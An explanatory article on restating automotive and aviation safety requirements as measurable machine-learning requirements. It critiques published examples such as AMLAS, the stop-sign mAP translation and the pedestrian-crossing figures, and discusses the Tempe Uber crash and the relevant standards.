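# Restating system safety requirements as machine-learning requirements, and showing that the two are equivalent

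## The safety requirement, the component and the model's scores

A safety requirement is a statement of what a system, or part of it, must do to avoid hurting anyone. Engineers who build cars, aircraft and medical devices write these requirements early, often before they have chosen how each part will work. A requirement on a brake controller might specify how much deceleration it must deliver and how soon, but not which chips or code it uses. Once the controller is built, the engineers test it against the requirement.

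Machine learning makes the last step harder. A learned model, such as a neural network that finds pedestrians in camera images, gets its behaviour from examples instead of a written specification. Its developers judge it by scores on test data, such as the share of pedestrians it finds or the distance between their predicted and actual positions. Someone has to turn the safety requirement into a requirement on those scores, and then show that a model that meets the new requirement also meets the safety requirement. Much of the published work on this deals with perception, the part of a system that turns sensor readings into a description of its surroundings.

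### From the hazard to the model

Suppose a self-driving car is approaching a pedestrian crossing. The hazard is that the car hits someone. A system safety requirement addresses that hazard for the whole vehicle, for example by stating that the car shall stop in time for anyone who is crossing. Engineers then work out how each component could contribute to the hazard and assign it the part of the system requirement that it has to meet, called its allocated requirement. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) describes this step for components such as pedestrian detectors and lane keepers.

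*Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) presents a method for arguing that a learned component is safe. It gives an example requirement for the car's object detector. When the car is 50 metres from the crossing, the detector shall identify pedestrians on or close to the crossing in their correct position. At this stage, the requirement is "independent of any ML technology or metric". It is component-agnostic, so a laser scanner with hand-written rules could meet it, and in principle so could a neural network.

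The ML-specific requirement, one level further down, restates the same demand in quantities that a developer can measure on the model. For the crossing, these quantities involve boxes and pixels. The model here is the trained network alone, whereas the component also includes the hardware and software that run it. A demand for an answer within a tenth of a second makes sense only for the component, because a network has no speed until it runs on a processor.

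The 2025 journal version of the York method, *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems*, uses a stop sign as its example and gives more of the numbers. Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues (2025) first ask how many missed stop signs per 1,000 miles would be acceptable, perhaps by comparison with a careful and competent human driver. They combine this with the number of stop signs the car will meet in 1,000 miles to get a tolerable chance of missing any one of them. The camera's frame rate and the car's decision-making logic determine how many detections per sign the car needs, and the car's top speed and worst-case braking determine how far from the sign those detections must happen. The resulting requirement is correct detection in 95% of the frames in which a stop sign on the car's path is within 80 metres. The paper lists these factors but does not show the arithmetic that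 leads to 95%. A percentage of frames is already close to a model score, so the boundary between the two levels is less clear in practice than the 2021 definition suggests.

All of these requirements hold only within the operational design domain (ODD), the conditions in which the system is designed to operate. Uber's test cars in Tempe, Arizona, had a fairly simple ODD in 2018. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), they drove themselves by day or night, but only on premapped routes that excluded highways, at no more than 45 mph, and not in heavy rain or snow.

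### The pipeline around the model

The rest of the car affects how demanding the detector's requirement must be. Hawkins and colleagues point out that the requirement can be less demanding if a second, non-learned channel also detects the same pedestrians, and that a human who is ready to take over is part of the system too.

In a typical car, a camera or other sensor supplies raw data, and the perception model finds objects in it. A frame is one input to the model, such as a camera image or laser scan, together with the model's output for that input. A tracker links detections across frames to estimate each object's speed and heading, a planner decides how the car should respond, and the brakes and steering carry out the plan. The automated braking system in *From Failure to Alignment* (2026) has a much shorter chain, in which a learned pedestrian detector feeds a braking controller with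 fixed logic. The controller brakes only when the detector reports someone within a set distance.

A longer chain of components can compensate for a model's errors. The stop-sign detector processes many frames of the same sign, so an error in one frame may not affect the car's decision. *Mind the Gaps* (Burton, Habli and colleagues, 2019) gives an example in which a model assigns an object an 83% probability of being a pedestrian in one video frame and 26% in the next, although the two frames look the same to a human. A tracker that combines several frames could smooth out this difference.

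The tracker in Uber's test cars, by contrast, ignored an object's earlier positions whenever the object's label changed. On the night of 18 March 2018, one of the cars killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe. Radar detected her 5.6 seconds before impact. Based on the NTSB's figures for speed and braking limits, the car was then some 110 metres away and could have stopped in a little over 40. But the software labelled her a vehicle, then an unknown object, then switched between the two several times before labelling her a bicycle for a while. After each change, it predicted her path without using her earlier positions, and it usually treated an object without a history as stationary.

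The software did not place the pedestrian fully in the car's path until 1.2 seconds before impact. By then, braking within the system's limits could not have prevented the collision. Uber had also programmed a one-second pause before any emergency braking because it was concerned about false alarms. It relied on the human operator as the main safeguard, but she had been looking down, away from the road, for most of the last six seconds before impact.

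In a single frame, labelling a person as a bicycle is a fairly mild mistake, because the model has still found something solid in roughly the right place. The rest of the pipeline made the mistake much worse. Uber later changed the software to keep an object's history when its label changed and to allow for people crossing mid-block, and it removed the pause. When the company simulated the crash with a later version, the car braked more than four seconds before the original moment of impact and avoided her. It is unclear how much of that came from the better tracking, because the new version also recognised her as a pedestrian.

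### Why a developer cannot train against the sentence

The York sentence about the crossing gives a developer nothing to compute. Training adjusts a model to reduce a numerical gap between its outputs and the labels people have given to example images, and testing counts the remaining errors. Neither step measures risk. Hawkins and colleagues give the example of a 40 mph sign. Reading it as 30 does little harm and reading it as 70 could do a great deal, but a plain count of errors treats the two alike. The risk of an error also depends on the circumstances. Shahbeigi and Hawkins (2025) note in their survey of the field, *Specifying Safety Requirements for Machine Learning Components in Autonomous Systems*, that missing a speed limit sign is less risky on an empty highway than on a busy one.

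Then there is the word "pedestrian". Everyone knows what it means until they have to write it down. A learned model gets its meaning from the labels, and people do not label consistently: Shahbeigi and Hawkins cite an experiment in which people sorted the same web pages twice, four weeks apart, and agreed with their own earlier labels only 81% of the time. (Street scenes may well be easier than web pages.)

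Practical reasons also affect which people a dataset counts as pedestrians. *nuScenes* (2020), a public collection of driving data, includes adults, children, construction workers and police officers as pedestrians in its detection task. The task excludes wheelchairs, strollers and personal mobility devices because it drops categories with fewer than 10,000 labelled examples. A detector could therefore miss every wheelchair user in the data without lowering its score. ASAM's *Enumeration PedestrianCategory*, part of an industry standard for describing traffic to simulators, lists animals as a type of pedestrian, and users should now enter a wheelchair as a vehicle.

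"Correct position" has a similar problem. A pedestrian covers many pixels, so someone must decide which part of the body marks the position. Hawkins and colleagues suggest the edge nearest the roadway.

The sentence also makes no allowance for error when it requires the detector to identify the pedestrians. Every learned detector misses some pedestrians, so the sentence, read literally, would rule out every learned detector. A usable version has to state a tolerable error rate, and the sentence doesn't indicate what that rate should be.

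Burton and colleagues call the underlying problem the semantic gap, meaning the difference between what people implicitly intend a system to do and the explicit specification engineers build it from. They trace the gap to an environment too varied and changeable to describe in full, the complexity of the system, and the transfer of decisions from people to machines. The last seems the most important for the crossing, because nobody ever had to define a pedestrian for a human driver.

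The Tempe crash shows the gap at a higher level too. The nearest crosswalk was 380 feet (about 116 metres) away, so the York requirement would not have covered the woman. A real car would have other requirements, but the NTSB found that Uber's design did not consider jaywalkers either.

In machine learning, examples stand in for the definition that nobody managed to write. Burton and colleagues argue that this only moves the difficulty, because the developer must now demonstrate that the learned behaviour matches the intent. Dangerous events are also rare, so the data contain the least information about the cases that matter most for safety. *Connected Dependability Cage* (2026) describes the step from high-level goals to pixel-level specifications as a major open issue. In deployed vehicles, according to *Toward Fully Autonomous Driving* (2026), developers usually close the gaps they discover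 by adding new functions, which makes the cars more complex and does not address the gap in general.

### What a developer can measure

The basic scores are calculated from counts. Suppose a developer tests a detector on 1,000 frames, of which 100 show one pedestrian each and 900 show none. The counts below are invented.

| | Pedestrian present | No pedestrian |
|---|---|---|
| Model reports a pedestrian | 90 true positives | 30 false positives |
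| Model reports nothing | 10 false negatives | 870 true negatives |

A false negative is a miss and a false positive is a false alarm. The usual scores are ratios of these counts:

- Recall is the share of the pedestrians present that the model finds: 90 out of 100, or 90%. The miss rate is the remaining 10%.
- Precision is the share of the model's reports that are right: 90 out of 120, or 75%.
- Accuracy is the share of all answers that are right: 960 out of 1,000, or 96%.

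Accuracy is the most misleading of these scores for safety. A model that never reported anybody would score 90% here, because most of the frames are empty. Accuracy is also hard to calculate for object detection in general, because an image contains endless places where no pedestrian stands and there is no natural way to count them all as true negatives. Recall is closer to what a safety engineer cares about, but Shahbeigi and Hawkins warn that high recall doesn't directly imply safe operation, nor low recall unsafe operation. The ten misses might all be people far away on the pavement, or all people in front of the car.

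Detectors also have to locate objects, usually with a bounding box, a rectangle drawn around the object in the image. Intersection over union (IoU) measures how closely that box matches the one a human labeller drew. It is the area the two boxes share divided by the total area they cover together, so a perfect match scores 1. If the model's box is the right size but sits half a width to the side, the overlap is half a box, the union is one and a half, and the IoU is one third. Tests often require an IoU of at least 0.5 before a detection counts, so this one would count as both a miss and a false alarm, even though the car might well still have braked.

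Position error is the distance between the reported and true positions, in pixels or metres. The conversion between the two units depends on how far the object is from the camera. With a focal length of 1,000 pixels, an error of five pixels corresponds to a sideways error of 25 centimetres at 50 metres and 50 centimetres at 100 metres.

Recall and precision therefore depend on how close a detection must be to count as correct, and on how confident the model must be before it reports anything. If the developer lowers the confidence threshold, recall rises and precision usually falls. Average precision summarises this trade-off by averaging precision over levels of recall, and mean average precision (mAP) averages the result over object classes. The matching rule can change average precision considerably. On *nuScenes*, which matches objects by distance on the ground, one early detector scored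 49.9% average precision for pedestrians when a detection had to lie within half a metre, and 66.8% on the same data when the limit was four metres. This matters for a requirement about people "on or close to the crossing", because a four-metre error could place a person on the pavement instead of the road, or the reverse.

### The safety case

Engineers use such scores as evidence in a safety case, which is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a given use in a given environment. Standards and regulations call for safety cases in nuclear power, medical devices and air traffic control.

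Many engineers draw the argument as a diagram in Goal Structuring Notation (GSN). The top box contains a goal, a claim such as "the object detector satisfies its allocated safety requirements in the defined environment". A strategy explains how the argument splits that goal into smaller ones, which are split further until each rests on evidence, such as a test result. Other boxes contain the context, the assumptions and the justifications for particular steps. If the context changes, for example because the car moves to a city outside its ODD, the argument is no longer valid as written.

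Paterson and colleagues' diagram for a learned component includes the assumption that the wider safety process has identified the right requirements for it. The safety case for the whole vehicle has to support that assumption, because an argument about the detector alone could be sound at every step and still leave out a person crossing mid-block.

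## What has to be shown when a requirement is restated

Whoever restates a safety requirement as a machine-learning requirement has to show that a model with the required scores also meets the safety requirement. Otherwise, a developer could prove that a detector finds 95% of pedestrians, as required, and the car could still be dangerous because 95% was the wrong requirement.

### Assumptions, specification, requirement

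Requirements engineers worked out the general form of this task long before carmakers used neural networks. Pamela Zave and Michael Jackson, in *Four Dark Corners of Requirements Engineering* (1997), kept three kinds of statement apart. A requirement describes what people want to be true in the world, such as cars stopping for pedestrians. A specification describes what the machine does at the point where it meets the world. Assumptions describe how everything else behaves, whatever the machine does. The engineer has to show that

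assumptions + specification ⇒ requirement

The arrow stands for entailment: the requirement must hold in every situation where the assumptions hold and the machine meets its specification. Engineers call the reasoning that shows this a satisfaction argument.

Take a car approaching the crossing at 50 km/h, with the requirement that it stops before reaching anyone on the crossing. Suppose the specification is that the detector reports everyone on the crossing by the time the car is 40 metres away. Nothing about stopping follows until someone adds assumptions about the brakes and the road. If the brakes act half a second after the report and slow the car at 7 metres per second squared, the car needs about 21 metres and the argument works. On a wet road that allows only 3 metres per second squared, it needs 39 metres, which is uncomfortably close. On ice that allows 1, it needs more than 100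 metres, and the car can hit someone even though the detector has met its specification perfectly. (The figures are invented, and they ignore people who step onto the crossing later.)

The same form applies when engineers restate an allocated requirement for a learned model, with the allocated requirement as the requirement and the ML-specific requirement as the specification. The restatement is sufficient if, under the stated assumptions, every model that meets the ML-specific requirement also meets the allocated one.

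The converse is that every model that meets the allocated requirement also meets the ML-specific one. Without it, the new requirement can be far too strict. Requiring a model to detect every pedestrian within 500 metres in every frame would keep the crossing safe, but it would also reject detectors that are safe at 50 km/h. In the extreme case, a requirement that no model can meet is logically sufficient for any safety requirement, because no model can meet it and still do harm, but it is useless in practice. The converse keeps the new requirement as achievable as the original, and a restatement that is sufficient and also satisfies the converse is equivalent to the original.

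Safety only requires the restated requirement to be sufficient, meaning that meeting it ensures the original is met. Engineers often make it stricter than necessary on purpose. They might demand detection at 60 metres where 40 would do, to leave a margin for things they haven't modelled. This may be why "equivalence" in this literature often means sufficiency under stated assumptions. In their overview, Paterson and colleagues tell engineers to translate the component's requirements into ML-specific ones and "demonstrate their equivalence", but when they describe the step in detail, they ask engineers to justify that the new requirements sufficiently capture the intent of the old ones.

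Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021) use "equivalence" in much the same way in a set of safety-argument templates for the UK's defence laboratory. The templates replace the claim that a component has some property with the claim that it meets a set of requirements, and a side claim has to justify the equivalence of the two. To support it, engineers show that the requirements are well-defined, complete and valid, where "valid" means that they reduce risk to a tolerable level and as far as is practicable. Most of this concerns whether the requirements are sufficient. Whether they are necessary comes up only in a checklist of desirable qualities, which includes "necessary" along with "feasible".

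### Equal recall, unequal danger

Suppose two detectors are tested on the same 1,000 pedestrians and each finds 950 of them, but detector A misses only pedestrians beyond 60 metres and detector B misses only pedestrians within 20 metres.

| Distance from the car | Pedestrians | Found by A | Found by B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Within 20 m | 200 | 200 | 150 |
| 20 to 60 m | 500 | 500 | 500 |
| Beyond 60 m | 300 | 250 | 300 |
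| All | 1,000 | 950 | 950 |

Both detectors have a recall of 95%, so both meet a 95% recall requirement. At 50 km/h, with the dry-road brakes from the earlier example, detector A's misses matter little. The car needs 21 metres to stop, and it takes almost three seconds to get from 60 metres away to 21, so the detector has dozens more frames in which to find the person.

Detector B misses a quarter of the people closest to the car. If someone steps out from behind a van 15 metres ahead, no earlier frame shows them. A car travelling at 50 km/h can't stop in that distance, but prompt braking would reduce the impact speed to about 32 km/h. At 30 km/h, the car would stop after 9 metres. With detector B, the car wouldn't brake promptly at either speed for one in four of these people.

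Recall could instead be set separately for each distance, but the right distances depend on the operational design domain. At 100 km/h the same car needs 69 metres to stop, so some of the people detector A misses are now close enough that the car should already be braking. *The missing link* (Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues, 2021) also distinguishes hazardous misses near the car from possibly harmless ones far away. It defines error classes such as "a miss within 20 metres" so that engineers can count the two separately.

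### Other ways to get it wrong

Recall was the wrong metric for the two detectors because it gives every miss the same weight. A restatement can also leave out a type of error, depend on a false assumption about the rest of the system, use the wrong mix of conditions, or add up errors over time incorrectly.

A restated requirement can easily omit a type of error. Hawkins and colleagues translate the requirement to identify pedestrians into a limit on bounding boxes: every box the model produces may be at most 10% larger, in any dimension, than the smallest box that would contain the whole pedestrian. A model that never produces a box would meet this limit, though the limit looks reasonable on its own. They close this gap by adding requirements about position and about detecting the people who are present. A restatement can also limit misses but omit false alarms. For stop signs, Paterson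 and colleagues add a limit on false detections because a car that stops for no reason could lead to a rear-end collision or a sudden overtaking manoeuvre.

False assumptions about the rest of the system are harder to notice, because the model's own test results don't reveal them. In one example, Bloomfield and colleagues consider two cameras, each with its own detector that has a recall of 0.85. They put the probability that both detectors miss a vehicle at 2%, roughly 0.15 times 0.15. Multiplying is valid only if the detectors fail independently, so Bloomfield and colleagues ask for test evidence of independence. If low sun blinds both cameras at once, the true figure could be as high as 15%. Each detector would still meet its requirement of 0.85, but that requirement would be far too weak.

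The test data can have the wrong mix of conditions even when the metric is right. Say a detector finds 99% of pedestrians by day and 80% at night. On test data with nine daytime pedestrians for every night-time one, it scores 97.1%. If the car meets half its pedestrians at night, the same detector finds 89.5% overall.

How errors are distributed over time also matters. The stop-sign requirement is correct detection in 95% of the frames in which a sign is within 80 metres. A detector could meet this by missing an occasional frame of every sign, which would probably not affect how the car drives. If each sign appears in the same number of frames, it could also do so by detecting 950 of 1,000 signs in every frame and missing the other 50 completely. Paterson and colleagues started from the number of signs a car may miss per 1,000 miles, and a percentage of frames pooled over all signs doesn't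 control that number.

### How the York method argues the step

In AMLAS, the York method, the requirements are restated in the second of six stages. Safety engineers and developers first write the ML-specific requirements. These must always cover performance, measured by scores such as error rates, and robustness, which is how well the model works on inputs that differ from its training data, for example because a road is flooded or a sensor is failing. Hawkins and colleagues insist that the requirements concern the outputs that the system's safety analysis identified as safety-related, and they rule out generic measures of quality.

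Writing the requirements tends to reveal unstated assumptions, such as how often a sensor gives no reading. The engineers must record each one, either in the description of the operating environment or as a further requirement. They also analyse the model's outputs for new ways of failing and report their findings to the system-level safety assessment, where these may change the rating of a hazard. The process is therefore iterative and can change the original requirement.

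The engineers then validate the new requirements, usually in one of two ways. Domain experts can review the documents and judge whether a component that meets the requirements would make the system safe. Or the team can simulate the system with a component that meets the requirements, run it through a set of scenarios and observe the outcome.

Both methods are weaker than entailment. A review depends on the experts thinking of the situation that breaks the requirement. Simulating one component isn't enough, because many different components can meet the same requirement. A team that simulated detector A would see a safe car and might approve a requirement of 95% recall, which detector B also meets. A simulation tests sufficiency only if the simulated component makes the worst errors that the requirement allows, and Hawkins and colleagues don't specify this.

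The last step is to write the argument down in Goal Structuring Notation. Its top claim is that the model satisfies the safety requirements allocated to the component. Two claims support it:

- The validity claim: the ML-specific requirements correctly restate the allocated requirements. The evidence is the result of the review or simulation.
- The satisfaction claim: this particular model meets the ML-specific requirements. The evidence is mainly test results, along with arguments about the data and the training process.

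(The names are unfortunate. Zave and Jackson's satisfaction argument supports the validity claim.)

Separating the two claims matters because evidence for one can look like evidence for both. Hawkins (2025), in *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components*, a guide from the British standards body BSI, reports that the chosen stop-sign detector keeps its required score of 0.9 in artificial haze up to a strength of 0.5. This result supports the satisfaction claim, but it doesn't show whether 0.9 was the right score to require.

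Each part of the argument also has a written justification. In one, the team explains why its validation method was good enough. In another, it explains what made the translation difficult, what the ML-specific requirements cover, and which allocated requirements they don't fully cover. Timing requirements are the standard example of incomplete coverage, because timing also depends on the hardware. Hawkins and colleagues require the system safety process to deal with whatever the translation leaves out. If the ML team couldn't express a timing requirement and didn't record that, the system team might assume it had, and neither team would address the requirement.

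### A restatement that does not follow

Paterson and colleagues' stop-sign example shows how much can go wrong in a single translation. Besides meeting the 95% requirement, the component must not report a nonexistent sign in 1% or more of frames, and it must place signs within 1.2 metres of their true position. They replace all three requirements with one ML-specific requirement, a mean average precision (mAP) of at least 0.90, reasoning that mAP combines recall, precision and the accuracy of the boxes. Hawkins uses the same example in the BSI guide.

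The new requirement is too weak. A detector that finds 90% of the signs with no false alarms, and never finds the rest, has an average precision of 0.90 but misses twice as many frames as the original requirement allows. Average precision also summarises performance over all confidence thresholds, but the car uses only one, so a badly chosen threshold could cause many more misses without changing the score.

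The restatement can also be too strict. Suppose 100 frames in 10,000 contain a stop sign, and the detector finds 95 of them and raises 98 false alarms in the other 9,900. It meets the original limits on misses and false alarms, but its precision is 49%. If its false alarms and correct detections have similar confidence scores, its average precision is about 0.47, far below the required 0.90.

To justify the threshold, Paterson and colleagues propose calculating distances from the video images and showing that a box overlap that violates the mAP requirement also violates the 1.2-metre limit. Hawkins proposes the same check. It shows that a bad overlap means a bad position, but safety requires the converse, that a bad position always produces a bad overlap. Otherwise, a test of overlap could miss a bad position.

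Suppose, as an invented example, that a sign is 80 metres away, the car judges distance from the sign's apparent size, and a detection counts if its intersection over union (IoU) with the true box is at least 0.5. A box with the right centre and sides 71% of the correct length has an IoU of 0.5 and leads the car to estimate 113 metres. Smaller boxes give even longer estimates, so every undersized box that fails the overlap test also breaks the 1.2-metre limit on distance error, and the proposed check succeeds. But a similar box with an IoU of 0.6 passes the overlap test and gives an estimate of 103 metres, an error of 23 metres. Keeping the error to 1.2 metres would take an IoU of about 0.97.

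This is only an illustration, and Hawkins does warn that a composite score requires an understanding of how its three measures combine. But it is the published worked example of this step, and keeping three separate requirements would have avoided most of the trouble. Wording a requirement clearly is also difficult. The BSI guide restates the limit on false alarms as a requirement that, where no sign exists, the component "shall not detect a stop sign with a probability > 99% per frame". This presumably means that the component must report no sign in more than 99% of such frames, but it can also be read as allowing the component to report a nonexistent sign in 99% of them.

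### The same step as a contract

In 2019, Burton, Gauerhof and colleagues, in *Confidence Arguments for Evidence of Performance in Machine Learning*, put the obligation on a model into a short formula. The simplest version would require the model's output to equal the correct output for every possible input, but that needs a full specification of the correct outputs, which is what machine learning was supposed to do without. They use a contract instead:

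for every input i in I, if A(i) holds, then G(i, M(i)) holds

Here I is the set of inputs the model could receive, M(i) is the model's output for input i, A is the set of assumptions about the input and its surroundings, and G is the safety guarantee. For the crossing, A might be that a person is on the crossing, within 40 metres and at least half visible, and G might be that the model reports that person. The contract requires nothing of the model for inputs that don't meet A, so the rest of the system has to handle them. Testers can look for an input that meets A but for which the output violates G, since one such input is enough to show that the model doesn't satisfy the contract.

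No learned detector would meet that contract for long, so Burton and colleagues weaken it to require only that, for inputs that meet the assumptions, the guarantee holds with more than a stated probability. This makes the choice of assumptions critical. If they cover pedestrians at any distance, detectors A and B from the earlier example both score 95%. If they cover only pedestrians within 20 metres, detector A scores 100% and detector B scores 75%.

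Burton and colleagues mark six points in the safety case where engineers must support the contract with further argument. One argument must show that the contract's assumptions are true of the operational design domain and the neighbouring components. Another must show that the performance the contract demands is sufficient to fulfil the system's safety requirements, which is the sufficiency question again. They assign both to the system-level safety case and concentrate on whether test data can support the performance claim. The requirements in their pedestrian case study accordingly use letters in place of numbers: less than FN% missed pedestrians per frame, and less than V pixels of vertical error. Burton and colleagues leave others to choose and defend those numbers.

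### Two claims with nothing between them

Bloomfield and colleagues' templates show what a safety case looks like without that part. They give examples of claims that evidence available in 2021 might support. One claim, about the whole vehicle, is that it crashes at most 89 times per million miles, with 95% confidence. The templates put the figure for conventional vehicles in the USA at about 2. Another claim, about a single component, is that YOLOv3, a widely used object detector, correctly identifies traffic lights in 87% of the images that contain them.

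Salay and colleagues quote both claims and point out that the template doesn't address how the detector's performance affects the crash rate. As a crude estimate, if the car passed one traffic light per mile, took one image of each and crashed whenever it missed one, a 13% miss rate would cause 130,000 crashes per million miles, nearly 1,500 times the claimed limit. Most misses don't cause crashes, because many lights are green, the camera gets many images of each one, and other drivers brake. But the argument has to account for a factor of that size, and each of these reasons is an assumption that has to be quantified.

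Bloomfield and colleagues call their example claims "rather speculative" and say the claims illustrate the mismatch between the measures a safety case needs and the ones developers usually report. They also supply some of the intermediate evidence, including a traffic-light system that detected every red light in its test data within 1.6 seconds, at a distance of at least 80 metres. That distance bears much more directly on safety than 87% of images does, because an engineer can compare it with the car's stopping distance. Their list of weaknesses includes performance scores that are hard to compare and combine, for which they propose only further research.

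Salay and colleagues found the same gap in an earlier safety-case pattern by Picardi and colleagues, which requires engineers to refine system requirements into ML requirements but gives no details on how to do it. The template by Salay and colleagues starts from a limit on crashes and works down to limits on missed frames.

### What the standards ask for

A standard could require only traceability, a recorded link from each ML-specific requirement to the requirement it came from. This link helps engineers find what to revisit when something changes, but it is not evidence that the restatement is right. For example, the mAP requirement for stop signs can be traced to three requirements, but meeting it does not ensure that any of them is met.

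According to Hawkins, ISO/PAS 8800, the international specification on AI safety for road vehicles, requires developers to trace each refined requirement to an allocated requirement, an assumption, a critical scenario or a possible cause of failure. They must also justify that the refined requirements are reasonable for achieving the allocated requirements or for preventing or mitigating the AI system's insufficiencies.

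That requires an argument, though a fairly weak one. "Reasonable" is much weaker than entailment, and the "either/or" seems to let a team justify its requirements by the weaknesses they address, without showing that the allocated requirement follows. A later clause partly compensates by requiring developers to confirm that the AI system fulfils its allocated requirements once it is part of the vehicle. They must also tell the team responsible for the larger system about any part of the input space where it does not.

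ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise without any fault, for example when a sensor works as designed but can't handle the scene. In the BSI use case, engineers use it with the older functional-safety standard, ISO 26262, to analyse the vehicle and derive the stop-sign requirements before restating them for a model. ISO/PAS 8800 requires them to justify the restatement.

Aviation has no finished equivalent. The standards bodies SAE International and EUROCAE are preparing a joint standard for machine learning, numbered ARP6983 and ED-324. EUROCAE's *WG-114* page lists it as a draft due for publication on 31 December 2026. Their August 2025 slides, *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), gave an earlier target of June 2026, after a first ballot had drawn about 1,800 comments. The first issue will cover only supervised models that stop learning before deployment, and only up to assurance level C, which excludes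 functions whose failure could be hazardous or catastrophic.

The slides list several ways in which machine learning departs from existing certification practice: engineers work from data, and humans can't directly understand the design that training produces or trace it directly to functional needs. The draft relies on requirements set at system level, a controlled process and measured performance. The slides describe safety in ML as "synonymous with performance at thresholds and error acceptance". That is true only once someone has shown that the thresholds are right. How much of this an applicant will have to demonstrate depends on the final text.

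The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has so far relied mainly on guidance. In March 2024 it published Issue 2 of its concept paper on machine learning, which covers systems that assist people or work alongside them. A proposed Issue 3 extends the guidance to reinforcement learning, symbolic AI and advanced automation. EASA has also proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation, in response to the EU's AI Act. According to *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026), EASA had not yet responded to the comments on that proposal in September 2026, and a second proposal was to follow. Until the specifications are final, no binding AI-specific rule from EASA settles whether an applicant has to demonstrate sufficiency or only record where each requirement came from.

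## Writing the model's requirement: detecting pedestrians

ISO/PAS 8800 tells engineers to justify their ML-specific requirements, but they still have to find the numbers. For a pedestrian detector, they can do it in six steps:

1. Pick the outputs that matter for safety, which here are whether someone is present and where they are.
2. List the ways each output can be wrong, such as a miss, a false alarm or a position that is too far off.
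3. Set a tolerance for each error from the geometry of the scene, the car's speed and its brakes.
4. Fix the distances at which the tolerance applies and the number of frames over which to count errors.
5. State the conditions in which all this must hold, such as the light, the weather and people's poses.
6. Record whatever the model can't deliver on its own, so that the system's engineers deal with it.

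Setting the tolerances is the hardest part, and published examples often assert a figure here without deriving it.

### The figures for the crossing

Gauerhof, Hawkins and colleagues (2020) work through most of these steps in *Assuring the Safety of Machine Learning for Pedestrian Detection at Crossings*. Their example is a self-driving car that must stop at a crossing if a pedestrian is crossing. It drives on UK roads in daylight and has a stereo camera that takes 30 images a second. They assume that pedestrians cross only at crossings, and they don't consider needless stops, so the example has no limit on false alarms.

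The table lists their figures, followed by two that Hawkins and colleagues give as examples in the 2021 York guidance.

| Figure | Stated reason | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Identify pedestrians when the car is 50 m from the crossing | Comfortable braking distance from 60 km/h | Derived, with an error |
| Miss an object in no more than 1 frame in 5 | Limited computing power; the next component ignores single-frame changes | Partly derived |
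| Position within 50 cm | Leaves a sufficient safety margin | Asserted |
| "Close to the crossing" means within 1 m | Simplifies the scenario | Asserted |
| Boxes at most 10% oversized | Larger boxes mark free space as occupied | Need for a limit explained, figure asserted |
| Position of a chosen feature within 5 pixels | None | Asserted |
| Presence of a person identified with an accuracy of at least 0.93 | None | Asserted |

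Only the 50-metre figure has a calculation behind it, and the calculation is wrong. Gauerhof and colleagues assume that comfortable braking on a damp road slows a car by about 20 km/h every second, and conclude that a car travelling at 60 km/h needs around 50 metres to stop. At that rate it stops in three seconds and covers 25 metres, because its average speed is 30 km/h. Without braking, it would cover 50 metres in three seconds, which may be where the figure came from. The mistake is on the safe side because the extra 25 metres allow 1.5 seconds at full speed for the software to confirm the detection and for the brakes to respond, neither of which the calculation includes. A team that corrected the arithmetic and wrote 25 metres into the requirement would remove this unrecorded margin.

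The limit on missed frames depends on the rest of the pipeline. If the next component filters out changes that last a single frame, isolated misses do no harm. That doesn't explain why the limit is one in five. The wording also allows two misses in a row if testers divide the video into blocks of five frames, because a detector may miss the last frame of one block and the first frame of the next. Applying the limit to every run of five consecutive frames would rule this out.

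The one-metre rule looks more doubtful. Gauerhof and colleagues treat everyone within a metre of the crossing as about to cross, which they rightly call conservative, but they also assume that anyone further away won't cross before the car arrives. If someone is 3 metres from the crossing and walking towards it at 1.4 metres per second when a car travelling at 60 km/h is 50 metres away, they come within a metre of the crossing after 1.4 seconds. The car is then 26 metres away and needs 25 metres to stop.

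The 10% limit applies to the boxes that people draw on training and test images. If a labeller's box cuts off an arm, a model can match the label and still break the 50 cm limit. If the box is too big, the model learns to treat empty road as part of a person. These are good reasons to have a limit, but they don't justify setting it at 10%. For someone half a metre wide, 10% is 5 cm. With a focal length of 1,000 pixels, that is one pixel at 50 metres, and few labellers could work that precisely.

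Five pixels is compatible with 50 cm sideways, since at the same focal length it amounts to 25 cm at 50 metres. The error in distance from the car can be much larger. If the software used one camera 1.3 metres above the ground and estimated distance from the point where a person's feet meet a flat road, an error of five pixels would place someone who is 50 metres away at 42 or 62 metres. A stereo camera measures distance by comparing two images, so it would need a separate limit on errors in that comparison.

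An accuracy of 0.93 doesn't guarantee that the detector stays within the limit on missed frames. If a detector misses a person in 7% of frames, and each miss is independent of the others, it misses two or more frames in about 4% of five-frame runs. Accuracy is also a poor metric, because even a useless detector can score above 0.93 if enough frames are empty.

### Filling in a template

A fixed form of words makes such omissions easier to spot. Shahbeigi, Hawkins and colleagues (2025), in *A Case Study on Defining Traceable Machine Learning Safety Requirements*, propose a template with slots for the context, the condition, the metric, the acceptance criterion, the number of inputs, the probability of failure and the confidence. With the figures for the crossing, it might read:

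*On UK roads in daylight, when the car is 50 metres from the crossing, the position error for anyone on or within a metre of the crossing shall be at most 50 cm in at least four of any five consecutive frames, with a probability of failure of at most … and a confidence of ….*

The last two slots stay empty because Gauerhof and colleagues give no figure for either.

But the template doesn't prevent a bad translation. Shahbeigi and colleagues apply it to a car that keeps to the centre of its lane. The system requirement is that the car's sideways position error shall not exceed 0.66 metres for more than 143 consecutive frames. For the model, they limit the mean squared error of correctly detected lane markings to 0.66. Squaring the errors changes the unit to square metres. A detector that was off by 0.8 metres in every frame would therefore pass, with a mean squared error of 0.64, and the car's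 position error could stay above 0.66 metres indefinitely.

Gauerhof and colleagues also used JAAD, a public set of driving videos from North America and Eastern Europe, to train a detector and compare it with their requirements. The detector's log-average miss rate, which averages the miss rate over a range of false-alarm settings, was 29% for people at least 50 pixels tall and 47% for people between 50 and 75 pixels tall. These results are poor, but they don't test the requirement. With the focal length used above, an adult 1.8 metres tall is only 36 pixels tall at 50 metres, so the test would exclude the people the requirement is about. Most people in the videos are also much closer to the car than that. The team didn't test the limit of one miss in five frames because they didn't have the rest of the pipeline. They concluded that a public dataset like this one can't satisfy their requirements.

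### SMIRK: a complete published case

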